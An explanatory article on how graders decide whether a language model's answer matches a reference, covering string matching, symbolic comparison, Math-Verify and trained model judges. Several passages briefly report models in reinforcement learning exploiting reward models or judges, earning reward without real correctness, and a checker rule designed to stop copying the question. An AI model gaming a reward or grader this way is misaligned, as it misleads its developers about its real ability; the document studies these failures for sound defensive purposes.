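# Deciding Whether Two Answers Are the Same When Grading and Rewarding Language Models

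## What answer grading is and where its verdicts are used

Answer grading means deciding whether a language model's answer to a question is correct, usually by comparing it with a correct answer stored in advance, called the reference answer. For multiple-choice questions, a program only has to compare letters. Free-form answers are harder to grade because the same fact can be stated in many ways, and two sentences that differ by a single digit can state different facts. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) trace this difficulty back to evaluation work from 2000, well before today's language models.

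A grader is any procedure that makes this decision, from a ten-line script to a large language model, and its output for one answer is a verdict. Papers about training mostly call the grader a verifier. Researchers use verdicts to score models on benchmarks and to train them, and training needs many verdicts. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports batches of 512 questions with 16 sampled responses to each. That makes 8,192 responses to grade per batch, far too many for people to read.

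### One question, five replies

Suppose a model is asked "When was Albert Einstein born?" and the stored reference is "He was born in 1879." Here are five replies it might give. The last column shows token F1, which Bulian and colleagues describe as one of the two standard metrics in question answering at the time. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply.

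| Reply | What it is | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| He was born in 1879. | The reference wording | 1.00 |
| Eighteen seventy-nine. | A paraphrase | 0.00 |
| 14 March 1879. | A more specific answer | 0.25 |
| He was born in 1878. | A wrong answer in nearly the same words | 0.80 |
| I don't know. | An abstention | 0.00 |

The ranking is poor because the only false statement in the table comes second, and the correct paraphrase scores the same as "I don't know". Exact match, the other standard metric, accepts only the reference wording.

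Even ordinary answers can mean the same thing but be written differently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grader errors, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal as numbers but share almost no characters. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and "the FBI". Better rules can handle some of these cases, such as converting number words to digits before comparing answers. People in this field disagree about how far such repairs can go.

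### Equivalent in reply to what?

Answer equivalence means that two answers say the same thing in reply to a given question, whatever their wording. In one of Bulian and colleagues' examples, the question asks what types of teachers are retiring the most, the reference answer is "secondary school teachers", and the candidate answer is "secondary school". The two are equivalent because the question already mentions teachers, but they would not be if it had asked about schools.

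Sometimes a grader needs context beyond the question to decide whether two answers are the same. "Queen Bees" is a fair substitute for "women" only for a reader of the passage in which Nikola Tesla used it as a metaphor. "February 2022" and "4 months ago" both answer "When were the last Olympics?" if someone asks in June 2022.

Bulian and colleagues turn this into a definition with two conditions. An answer is good in place of the reference if, given the question and its context,

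- it contains at least the relevant information that the reference contains, and
- it adds nothing misleading and no excessive padding.

This relation is asymmetric, because a reply that improves on the reference by adding relevant detail can still get full credit, but one that leaves out relevant detail fails.

Bulian and colleagues accept answers more specific than the reference, so "14 March 1879" passes when the reference is "1879". Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, do nearly the opposite. They accept a coarser answer than the reference, such as a year where the reference has a full date, and mark a finer one as incorrect, because a reference of "1879" can't be used to check the day and month. For example, "15 March 1879" is false but also agrees with "1879". Bulian and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations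 that a generative model may add an invented detail, and that in a small test their trained classifier generally accepted more specific answers. The two groups also grade for different purposes. Ellinger and Groh train models to give a coarser answer when the details are uncertain, which penalizing coarse answers would discourage.

One way to reduce the problem is to write more specific questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. They told their question writers to fix the scope of every answer, a rule that would have excluded the Einstein question. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" could be answered with Chicago or a law firm, so the writer had to ask "which city" or "which company". Similarly, writers had to replace "when" with "what year" or "what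 date".

Even when questions are tightly specified, the people who write the grading instructions have to make choices, and those choices can change. SimpleQA's grader is a prompted language model with three possible verdicts: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The original prompt listed the reply "1.75" as correct for a person whose height is 1.73 m. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the benchmark from Google, replaced the general rule about significant figures with an explicit range for each number. For that height the range is 1.72 to 1.74 m, which makes the same reply incorrect. It also changed the verdict from incorrect to not attempted for replies that list several candidates without settling on one.

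A model that abstains can also be graded incorrect if it adds a false claim. If a model is asked for the names of Barack Obama's children and replies "I don't know", it has not attempted the question. If it says it doesn't know the names but adds that he has three children, the answer is graded incorrect under both versions of the prompt, because he has two.

### Against a reference, or against each other

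Everything so far compares an answer with a reference. Other methods need no reference because they compare a model's answers with each other. They ask the model the same question several times and check whether it keeps giving the same answer. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, split these methods into two steps. A comparison step scores each pair of answers for whether they express the same answer to the question, producing an N-by-N table for N answers. An aggregation step then reduces the table to one number. In their example, the answers are "The capital of France is Paris", "The capital of France is Madrid" and "It's Paris". The comparison step should pair the two Paris answers, although the two long sentences look far more alike.

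Agreement is not correctness. If a model replies "1878" ten times out of ten, its answers agree perfectly and they are all wrong.

The two comparisons also use slightly different relations. Sorting answers into groups requires a relation that holds in both directions, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group only if each follows from the other. "Einstein was born on 14 March 1879" implies that he was born in 1879, but the reverse is not true. A grader can accept one such answer when the other is the reference, but this method puts them in separate groups. In their own data, the method separated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as answers to a question about the launch of a television service, and so treated the model as uncertain. They call the distinction probably irrelevant in that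 context.

A single study can make both comparisons with different methods. Wei and colleagues used a language model to grade answers against the reference. They also asked each question 100 times to see how often a model gave the same answer, and grouped those answers by string match.

### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

When an answer is objectively correct or incorrect, a grader that either accepts or rejects it can err by accepting an incorrect answer or rejecting a correct one.

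| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is correct** | Right verdict | False rejection, e.g. of "Eighteen seventy-nine" |
| **The answer is wrong** | False acceptance, e.g. of "He was born in 1878" | Right verdict |

A false rejection is a verdict of incorrect on a correct answer (papers call this a false negative), and a false acceptance is a verdict of correct on a wrong answer (a false positive). The false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. When most answers are correct, accuracy can hide a high false-acceptance rate. If a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right, a grader that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its false-acceptance rate is 100%. J, which is one minus the sum of the two rates, measures how well a grader separates correct answers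 from wrong ones, and it is zero for this grader.

Using the table requires knowing which row an answer belongs in. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) constructs answers for which this is known in advance. It rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, so a grader that rejects the result has made a certified false rejection. It also makes rewrites that must change the meaning, and accepting one of these is a certified false acceptance. This works well for fractions and decimals, but it is hard to see how it would work for an answer like "Queen Bees".

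An answer's row can also depend on what the grade is for. Gupta and Joshi note that if a reward's designer wants valid reasoning, accepting a correct final answer that a model reached through faulty steps counts as a false acceptance.

### How a verdict becomes an update

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training program rewards a model when an automatic grader accepts its answer. One round goes like this:

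1. The program draws a question and its reference answer from the training set.
2. The model samples a group of responses to that question.
3. The grader finds the final answer in each response and compares it with the reference. The program turns each verdict into a reward, say 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.
4. The program computes an advantage for each response, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group.
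5. The program adjusts the model's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

*DAPO* writes the reward in step 3 using a function named "is_equivalent", which takes the model's answer and the reference. The reward is 1 if the function holds and −1 otherwise. Deciding whether it holds involves all the difficulties described in the last few pages.

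The usual recipe for step 4 comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization, a training algorithm that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Write *μ* for the mean of the rewards in a group and *σ* for their standard deviation. The advantage of response *i* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it can't be zero. Scoring wrong answers as 0 or −1 makes no difference, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread cancels the choice of scale. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that what matters is how a response did relative to the other responses to the same prompt.

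Suppose the five Einstein replies formed one group. Real groups tend to be larger, and much of this training uses mathematics problems, but the arithmetic is the same. The table gives the advantages under three graders: a careful one that accepts the three true answers, an exact-match rule, and a lax one that accepts the three true answers and "1878".

| Reply | Careful grader | Exact match | Lax grader |
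|---|---|---|---|
| He was born in 1879. | +0.82 | +2.00 | +0.50 |
| Eighteen seventy-nine. | +0.82 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 14 March 1879. | +0.82 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| He was born in 1878. | −1.22 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| I don't know. | −1.22 | −0.50 | −2.00 |

Under exact match, the update pushes down the correct paraphrase as strongly as the wrong year, and more than doubles the push towards the reference wording. With the lax grader, the update boosts the wrong year as much as the right one, and the whole penalty falls on the only reply in which the model admitted ignorance. A wrong verdict shifts the mean and spread of the group's rewards, which changes the advantage of every other response in the group.

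If all the verdicts in a group are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round. *DAPO* discards such groups and samples more questions to fill the batch. A grader that rejects every correct answer in a group has the same effect as a question that is too hard for the model.

### Uncertainty scores and abstention training

An uncertainty score is a number that should be high when a model's answer is likely to be wrong. Researchers test the score using grading verdicts as labels of which answers are right and wrong. For example, Sarfati and colleagues had a language model match forecasts to outcomes, and based the correctness labels in their calibration experiments on those matches. Some scores, such as semantic entropy, are themselves computed by comparing sampled answers, so both the score and the test of it depend on decisions about whether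 answers are equivalent.

Abstention training teaches a model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing, and the verdict determines which guesses the training penalizes. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a correct number receives a reward of 1, "I don't know" receives 0, and a wrong or unreadable answer receives a penalty. R-Tuning, an older method, uses no rewards. In the version used in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), a judge grades the starting model's answers, and the model then learns to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" according to the grade.

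### Four positions

There are four broad ways to handle the comparison. Some systems use ordinary programs with fixed rules to clean up both answers and compare them as strings, numbers or formulas. Others ask a language model to judge whether the answers match. A third approach compares the graded model's own samples with one another, so it can work without a reference answer. The fourth changes the task or the reward so that there is little left to decide. For example, *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite mathematics problems so that every answer was an integer.

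Researchers disagree about which mistakes each method makes and how much those mistakes matter when a model trains on them. Findings on the second point appear contradictory. One paper is titled *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), while Gupta and Joshi's survey also covers work that found noisy training data destructive. Gupta and Joshi think most of the conflict disappears once one considers which kind of error each study meant. Hoche and colleagues argue that the weak point in uncertainty scores is the comparison step, which most earlier work borrowed ready-made from other tasks. If they are right, some of what looks like a model's uncertainty comes from the tool that compared its answers. Similarly, a model that learns when to say "I don't know" from a grader's verdicts may be learning where the grader fails as well as the limits of its own knowledge.

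## The case for fixed rules: string matching, normalization and symbolic comparison

A rule checker is a grader written as an ordinary program. It extracts the final answer from a response, cleans it up, and compares it with the reference using a fixed rule. Supporters of rule checkers acknowledge that these programs reject some correct answers. They argue that developers can find and fix those mistakes, and that it is hard for a model in training to earn reward from a fixed rule without being right.

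### Extract, normalize, compare

*Equivalence Match*, a guide in the documentation for NVIDIA's training software NeMo Gym, explains how to write these checkers. To illustrate its procedure, suppose the reference is "FBI", and a model first writes `\boxed{CIA}` but later in the same response corrects this and ends with `\boxed{The F.B.I.}`. Developers often tell models to mark the final answer with `\boxed`, a command from LaTeX, the typesetting language used in mathematics.

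1. The program finds the last box, so that the earlier guess doesn't count, and takes out "The F.B.I."
2. It converts the text to lowercase, which gives "the f.b.i."
3. It deletes the punctuation, which gives "the fbi".
4. It deletes the articles "a", "an" and "the" and any surplus spaces, which leaves "fbi".
5. It puts the reference through steps 2 to 4 as well, finds that the two strings are the same, and returns a reward of 1.

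Steps 2 to 4 are called normalization. This version goes by the name of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark from 2016.

Extracting the answer is harder than it looks. A pattern that reads up to the first closing brace turns `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` into `\frac{1`, so NVIDIA's code counts opening and closing braces instead. A program that searches a whole response for a multiple-choice letter may pick up the "A" at the start of a sentence.

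Normalization is safe only when the deleted characters carry no meaning. The steps above turn "1.5" into "15", "-5" into "5" and "hepatitis A" into "hepatitis", and they delete the multiple-choice answer "A" entirely. NVIDIA therefore advises developers to remove only differences that don't matter for the task. It also advises keeping extraction and comparison separate in the code, so that developers can tell from the logs whether the program found no answer or found one that didn't match.

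### Comparing strings

Exact match accepts a reply if it is identical to the reference, usually after normalization. Containment match accepts a reply if the reference occurs anywhere in it. If the reference is "1879", containment match accepts "He was born in 1879" without needing to extract the answer, but it also accepts "It was either 1878 or 1879". Containment match would be a poor training reward, since a model could earn the reward by listing every plausible year.

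An alias list stores several acceptable answers to one question, and the checker accepts a match with any of them. Lowercasing doesn't turn "Federal Bureau of Investigation" into "fbi", so the list needs both. NVIDIA recommends writing aliases as data, or generating them by rules that a person can review, and warns that open-ended synonym replacement can make the checker treat different answers as equal without anyone noticing. Bulian and colleagues are less hopeful about lists, because collecting more references is expensive and the returns diminish when the full set of correct phrasings may be very large.

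Token F1, the word-overlap score from the Einstein example, gives partial credit. If the reply has *c* words, the reference has *r* words and they share *o* of them, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2o}{c + r}$$

With several references, the reply gets the best of its scores. Here are three pairs, with articles removed before counting:

| Reply | Reference | Calculation | Token F1 | Is the reply right? |
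|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 1789 | 14 July 1789 | 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) | 0.67 | No |
| Barack Hussein Obama | Barack Obama | 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) | 0.80 | Yes |
| The early Polish state | Poland | 2 × 0 / (3 + 1) | 0.00 | It can be |

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives "the early Polish state" as an answer to a question about which states ruled Silesia. Someone who asked that question would probably be just as happy with "Poland".

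A cutoff between 0.67 and 0.80 would get the first two pairs right, but it would also accept "He was born in 1878", which gives the wrong birth year and scored 0.80. In an example from Bulian and colleagues, the question asks what is typical of the weather in Southern California besides sunny days, and the reference is "infrequent rain". The reply "rain" scores 0.67, although it suggests roughly the opposite. They also found that the mix of equivalent and non-equivalent answers was similar across all scores above zero, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean an answer is twice as good as one that scores 0.3.

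A measure that grades single answers badly can still be a usable reward. Saparina and Lapata trained a small Qwen model to list the possible readings of an ambiguous question with an answer to each, and for their conversational questions they used token F1 as the reward. They considered it less reliable than a model judge for final evaluation, but much faster and good enough to learn from. They also scored the trained model with a judge that had no part in the reward. On ambiguous questions, the trained model's F1 was 72.9, compared with 44.4 for the same model with prompting alone. The judge found 78.1% of the reference answers among the trained model's replies, up from 62.3%. So the model did get better at the task, though F1 probably rose more partly because the model learned to phrase its answers the way the references do.

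### Comparing mathematical expressions

Mathematical answers allow a better comparison because a program can calculate with them. Many checkers start with the test that needs the least computation and move on to the next only if it fails.

The first test compares normalized strings. The second reads both answers as numbers and accepts them if they are close enough. In one of NVIDIA's examples, two numbers *a* and *b* match if

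$$|a - b| \le \max\left(10^{-6} \cdot \max(|a|, |b|),\; 10^{-6}\right)$$

Under this rule, 0.333333 matches one third but 0.3333 doesn't. The right tolerance depends on the units and the precision the question calls for. A poorly chosen tolerance accepts wrong answers, as *Where the Verifier Fails* found for large whole numbers.

The third test is symbolic, for answers such as *x*(*x* + 1) and *x*² + *x*, which are the same expression written in two ways. Checkers usually hand this test to a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas by the rules of algebra. SymPy, a free one for the Python language, is the common choice. The system stores each expression as a tree of operations, subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the result:

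$$x(x+1) - (x^2 + x) = x^2 + x - x^2 - x = 0$$

If the difference simplifies to zero, the answers are equivalent. This test always works for polynomials, because multiplying out the brackets and collecting like terms gives every polynomial a single standard form. Other expressions can require more rules. For example, a simplifier needs a trigonometric identity to reduce sin²*x* + cos²*x* − 1 to zero, and has to apply it at the right point. For these expressions, failing to reach zero doesn't prove that the answers differ, because the simplifier may have missed a step.

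Better software can't remove this gap entirely. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no program can decide, for every expression in a fairly ordinary class, whether it is zero everywhere. The class contains every expression you can build from a variable, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 using arithmetic, sines, exponentials and absolute values.

The idea of the proof is to hide a harder problem inside the expression. Take a polynomial equation *P* = 0 in several unknowns and ask whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Since sin(π*x*) is zero exactly when *x* is a whole number, the sum

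$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n)^2 + \sin^2(\pi x_1) + \dots + \sin^2(\pi x_n)$$

reaches zero only at a whole-number solution of the equation. Some further work, including a trick with absolute values, converts this into an expression that is zero everywhere if the equation has no such solution and non-zero somewhere if it has one. A program that could always recognize zero could then settle every equation of this kind, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no program can.

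The theorem is a limited problem for graders, because complete methods exist for numbers made of fractions and roots, which cover many textbook and competition answers. The symbolic test also tends to err in the safer direction, rejecting a correct answer when it can't simplify the difference to zero. It seldom accepts a wrong answer, apart from corner cases such as *x*/*x*, which SymPy reduces to 1 although it has no value at *x* = 0.

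Time is the more practical problem. Some simplifications take very long, and even a short reply can take very long to evaluate. For example, the number 9^(9^9) has about 370 million digits. NVIDIA recommends a time limit for this reason, and one of its checkers runs the comparison in a separate process that the main program can kill. *Where the Verifier Fails* allows five seconds per answer and counts time-outs separately from rejections. But a training program needs a numerical reward, and if it records a time-out as zero, a correct answer that is slow to check counts as wrong. A limit in seconds also makes the verdict depend on how busy the machine is, which slightly weakens the claim that rules always give the same result.

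### Math-Verify

Hugging Face's open-source library *Math-Verify* packages all of this. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, uses it for competition mathematics when Math-Verify is installed.

To extract an answer, Math-Verify tries a list of patterns, starting with the most specific. If a pattern matches in several places, it tries the last match first, and it keeps the first one it can convert to a SymPy expression. It also repairs common LaTeX errors, reads "x = 1" as 1 and "10%" as 0.1, and drops units, so that "10 cm" becomes 10. Dropping units is harmless only if the question fixes the unit.

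The comparison follows the cascade and has special rules for other kinds of objects. It compares matrices entry by entry, treats *a* < 2 and 2 > *a* as the same statement, and evaluates {1,3} ∪ {2,4} as equal to {1,2,3,4}.

Swapping the answer and the reference can change the verdict, and in one case Hugging Face designed its Math-Verify library to behave this way to protect training. Suppose the task is to solve an inequality and the reference is the interval (1, 2). Math-Verify rejects the reply 1 < *x* < 2, although it describes the same numbers, because a model could otherwise earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question without solving it. If the reference is the inequality and the reply is the interval, Math-Verify accepts the reply. The developers knowingly allowed some false rejections to prevent an exploitable error, meaning a false acceptance that the model could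 learn to trigger.

They also recommend stricter settings for rewards than for benchmarks. A benchmark is meant to test whether the model got the mathematics right, so it makes sense to repair a garbled fraction before grading it. In training they turn this repair off, so that the model earns the reward only if its LaTeX is valid.

### Why developers choose rules

Training can require millions of checks, so the compute each one takes matters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses in total. For mathematics, the checker compared a final answer in a fixed format with the reference. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. However, AIME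 answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which are about as easy to compare as free-form answers get.

DeepSeek's researchers give three reasons for not using neural reward models, which are networks trained to score responses, on reasoning tasks. They had seen models learn to exploit these networks in large-scale training, retraining the networks takes a lot of computing power, and using them complicates the process. DeepSeek did use reward models when training R1 on general requests, where no program can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on the preference reward risked the same exploitation.

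DeepSeek's experience is good evidence against reward models that score helpfulness without a reference answer, but it doesn't show that a model judge would fail at the much narrower task of comparing two short answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) addresses that task more directly, comparing rule checkers with model judges on mathematics. It found the judges more accurate on a fixed set of answers. In training, however, models learned to produce patterns that some judges wrongly accepted, and their rewards rose without a matching gain in correctness.

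Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, argues that fixed rules also help with debugging. If the reward is a known calculation, a developer can work out what training pushes the model towards. A bug in the reward looks the same on a training curve as a model that fails to learn, so Verma recommends testing the checker before training on good answers, bad answers and near misses. He also suggests saving the full responses and the version of the reward code, so that developers who later find a fault in the rule can regrade old responses without rerunning the model.

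The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the boldest case for fixed rules. It argues that a deterministic checker has no reward-model error to exploit and can fail only by passing an incorrect solution. This overlooks false rejections, the main complaint against rules. Verma more carefully points out that a model can still game a reward computed by a program if what the program checks differs from what the developer wants. He rates this gap as low for mathematics with a single answer and medium for search questions scored by exact match or token F1. When he trained a search agent on F1 alone, it made excessive tool calls and the training collapsed.

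NVIDIA advises developers to start with the narrowest rule that still accepts every valid answer. That means exact match for multiple-choice letters, normalized match where only the formatting varies, a tolerance for decimals, and symbolic comparison for formulas. Partial credit comes last, for tasks such as translation where quality is a matter of degree. Each broader rule accepts more answers, so by this reasoning a developer should widen the rule only to allow for differences found among valid answers.

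Reports from 2026 suggest that developers still use rules where they fit but no longer avoid model graders elsewhere. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that simple rule-based checkers or test cases are usually effective for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek now trains the model itself to grade responses against written criteria, which is quite a change from the caution of the year before. DeepSeek also reports most results for its base models as exact match, including those on SimpleQA Verified, whose creators grade it with a prompted language model. DeepSeek put 25 examples in each prompt, which presumably shows the model what form the answer should take.

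NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main stage of training "from Verifiable Rewards" with 21 environments, each a set of tasks with its own way of computing a reward. The environments, most of which NVIDIA has published in NeMo Gym, cover chat and safety as well as mathematics and code. A reward model trained on human preferences was also used throughout the stage. The phrase "verifiable rewards" therefore no longer guarantees that a fixed rule produced every reward.

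### Can brittleness be repaired?

Critics call rule checkers brittle, meaning that a trivial change in wording flips the verdict. Bulian and colleagues give the example of "Napoleon" as a reply to the question of whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806. The reference answer is "Napoleon's", so the reply scores zero on both exact match and token F1. Deleting the apostrophe doesn't help, because "napoleons" still doesn't match "napoleon".

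Defenders reply that such faults need fixing only once, and their best evidence is Hugging Face's repair of its public ranking of open models. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the ranking included 1,324 hard mathematics problems, and that the old checker only found an answer if the model introduced it with one particular sentence. It also failed to match 1/3 with 0.333333, or "k = 1" with 1. Hugging Face switched to Math-Verify by changing three lines of code, then regraded all 3,751 models. On average, each model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, mostly because the old checker couldn't read answers in boxes.

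The episode supports both sides. The repair was quick, and anyone can inspect it. But the faulty checker had been ranking models for months, and Hugging Face found the problem when it looked into why Qwen models scored so far below their developers' own figures. Higher scores don't prove better grading, since a checker that accepted everything would raise them even more. The list of correct answers that the old checker rejected and the new one accepts is better evidence. Hugging Face declared all of the listed issues fixed, yet *Where the Verifier Fails* later found Math-Verify rejecting correct expressions because they ended with a full stop or a line break. Xin, who ran that audit, rightly calls most of these failures trivial to fix, but they occurred in a library that people had already used to correct other checkers' mistakes.

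The other fix is to control the answer's format. Hugging Face recommends telling the model to put its answer in a box, and DeepSeek's training prompt asked for the answer between fixed tags. In training, a model that loses reward for a badly formatted answer can learn to format it properly, which makes false rejections rarer. But on a benchmark, a strict format mixes problem solving with instruction following, because a model that solves the problem but ignores the format gets the same zero as one that can't solve it.

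How well these repairs work depends on the form of the answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with Math-Verify and with model judges, and found that a strong judge mattered most when the answers were hard to verify. The choice of grader made less difference on a dataset with many numerical answers from competitions. Ordinary language is even harder for rules. A developer can handle "Napoleon's" with a rule about possessives, but no rule about letters and punctuation turns "the early Polish state" into "Poland", so someone has to add that phrase to the alias list before a model produces it.

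## The case for language models as judges of equivalence

The main argument for model judges is that they can recognize a correct answer even if its wording isn't on a list of accepted answers, such as "the early Polish state" for Poland. Supporters add that comparing two answers is much easier than finding one, so a judge can grade questions it couldn't answer itself. Bulian and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this was why their classifier worked so well.

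### BEM, a classifier from 2022

That classifier was BEM, short for BERT matching. To train it, Bulian and colleagues needed people to apply their definition of equivalence consistently. They showed each rater a question, a Wikipedia passage, the reference (as the "first answer") and the candidate (as the "second answer"), and asked up to four yes/no questions:

1. Is the second answer completely different?
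2. Would the second answer convey at least the same information as the first, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does the second answer remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

The rating ended when a rater answered yes to question 1 or 2. A pair counted as equivalent only if the rater answered no to question 1 and yes to question 2. An earlier version asked whether the second answer could replace the first, and raters were often confused about the details. The instructions avoided the word "equivalence" because people interpret it differently.

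The candidate answers came from older question-answering systems run on SQuAD, and the researchers removed any that matched a reference answer exactly. They collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples, and two ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time. They then trained BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, on 9,090 of the examples. The table shows how often each method agreed with the raters on the test examples.

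| Method | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% |
| Token F1, cutoff at 0.5 | 76.0% |
| Token F1, cutoff tuned on the training data | 82.9% |
| BEM | 89.7% |

Exact match scores 54.7% by rejecting everything, since the data contains no exact matches. Tuned F1 is the fairer baseline, and it reduces BEM's lead from 14 points to 7.

BEM also depended less than F1 on having references that covered an answer's aliases. When Bulian and colleagues used one reference per question instead of about three, the F1 scores of three question-answering systems fell by about 7.5 points, but their BEM scores fell by only about 4. On a harder set of questions, BEM still agreed with the researchers' own verdicts on 87% of 300 answers.

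### What a prompted judge sees

Today a developer can give a general language model written instructions instead of training a classifier on thousands of ratings. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CorpusQA*, did this for a benchmark of questions about large document collections, such as which companies meet some financial condition. They used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Their prompt is short and has the usual parts:

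- a role, which is an expert in checking whether two answers are the same
- the task, which is to decide whether the answers are equivalent "without attempting to solve the original problem"
- a standard, under which answers match if they have the same value or meaning, even in different notation
- an output format, which is an explanation followed by YES or NO
- the question, the model's answer and the reference

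Given "Eighteen seventy-nine" and "1879", the judge might write that both name the same year and finish with YES. A short program then reads the verdict. A language model writes its output in order, so asking for the explanation first lets the judge use it when choosing the verdict.

The ban on solving the problem keeps the judge to the easier task of comparing answers. In CorpusQA, the judge couldn't solve the problem anyway, because its prompt doesn't include the documents. The best model that Lu and colleagues tested got only half the questions right on collections of about a million tokens (word pieces), whereas the judge has a few lines to compare.

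The wording of the prompt also determines what counts as a match. CorpusQA's prompt labels the two texts "Answer 1" and "Answer 2" without identifying the reference, so the judge can't apply Bulian and colleagues' rule that a candidate must be at least as good as the reference. The prompt in *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. The judge must compare only the final answer, even if the reasoning is faulty, and require every part of a multi-part answer to match. There is also a third verdict for cut-off responses, repetitive responses and refusals.

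Small differences like these can greatly affect a judge's accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard cases from VerifyBench, another group's collection of grading decisions. The model was right 78.5% of the time with their prompt and 63.0% with VerifyBench's own. A prompted judge therefore needs testing together with its prompt, much as a rule checker needs testing with its extraction patterns.

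Judging without a reference is a different task, because the judge has to know or work out whether the answer is true. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, tested one version, P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked to rate its own answer. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Among answers to the same question, P(True)'s AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.72 across five models and four mathematics and science benchmarks, and it was worse than chance in five of the 20 combinations. A reference removes most of this difficulty, but somebody has to supply it.

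### Verifiers trained for the job

Large general models are expensive graders, so several groups have trained smaller ones only to compare answers. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) built one for reasoning models, whose responses can be very long and may change their answer along the way. The verifier reads the question, the whole response and the reference answer, and must find the final answer itself. This avoids the extraction patterns that often cause rule checkers to fail.

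Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 models on 24 benchmarks. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, labelled each response twice using different prompts. People labelled everything in the test sets, along with the training examples that involved harder mathematics problems or where GPT-4o's two labels differed. The researchers also rewrote answers to teach the verifier to ignore their form. For example, they generated three to five equivalent versions of each mathematical answer, and changed "The answer is B" to "The most appropriate answer is B". This gave them 43,204 training examples.

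On seven benchmarks kept out of training, the smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, gave the right verdict 95.5% of the time. A 14-billion-parameter version reached 96.7%, and GPT-4o reached 96.2%. Asking GPT-4o to reason first didn't help on these benchmarks, and on the main test set it raised the cost from $13.09 to $20.15. Math-Verify scored 55.5%, but that figure includes question types it wasn't designed for. On mathematics alone it scored 87.7%, against 94.8% for GPT-4o.

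However, a verifier learns whatever policy its labels follow. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to require strict string matching for short answers such as names, places and dates. An annotator who followed this rule literally would have marked "the FBI" wrong when the reference was "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A verifier trained on such labels can learn to reject correct answers because of their wording, which is the error it was supposed to fix.

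Liu and colleagues looked for harder cases. They had three Qwen models grade 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest with several prompts. Responses on which its verdicts agreed went into the training data. People labelled the others, which supplied most of VerifierBench, a test set of 2,817 responses.

The researchers expanded this training data with 24,294 synthetic examples based on mistakes that people had found in judges' verdicts, and 18,118 with rewritten formulas. The resulting verifier, CompassVerifier, comes in sizes from 3 to 32 billion parameters and scored between 85.0% and 90.8% on VerifierBench. GPT-4o scored 76.4% and the smallest xVerify model 79.8%.

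GPT-4o's score dropped 20 points between the two papers because VerifierBench consists largely of responses on which graders disagree. Scores on that benchmark are therefore a poor measure of accuracy on ordinary answers. CompassVerifier also had an advantage on VerifierBench because it was trained on data from the same pipeline. It still led on VerifyBench's hard cases, where its largest version scored 89.7% and the best xVerify model scored 83.2%.

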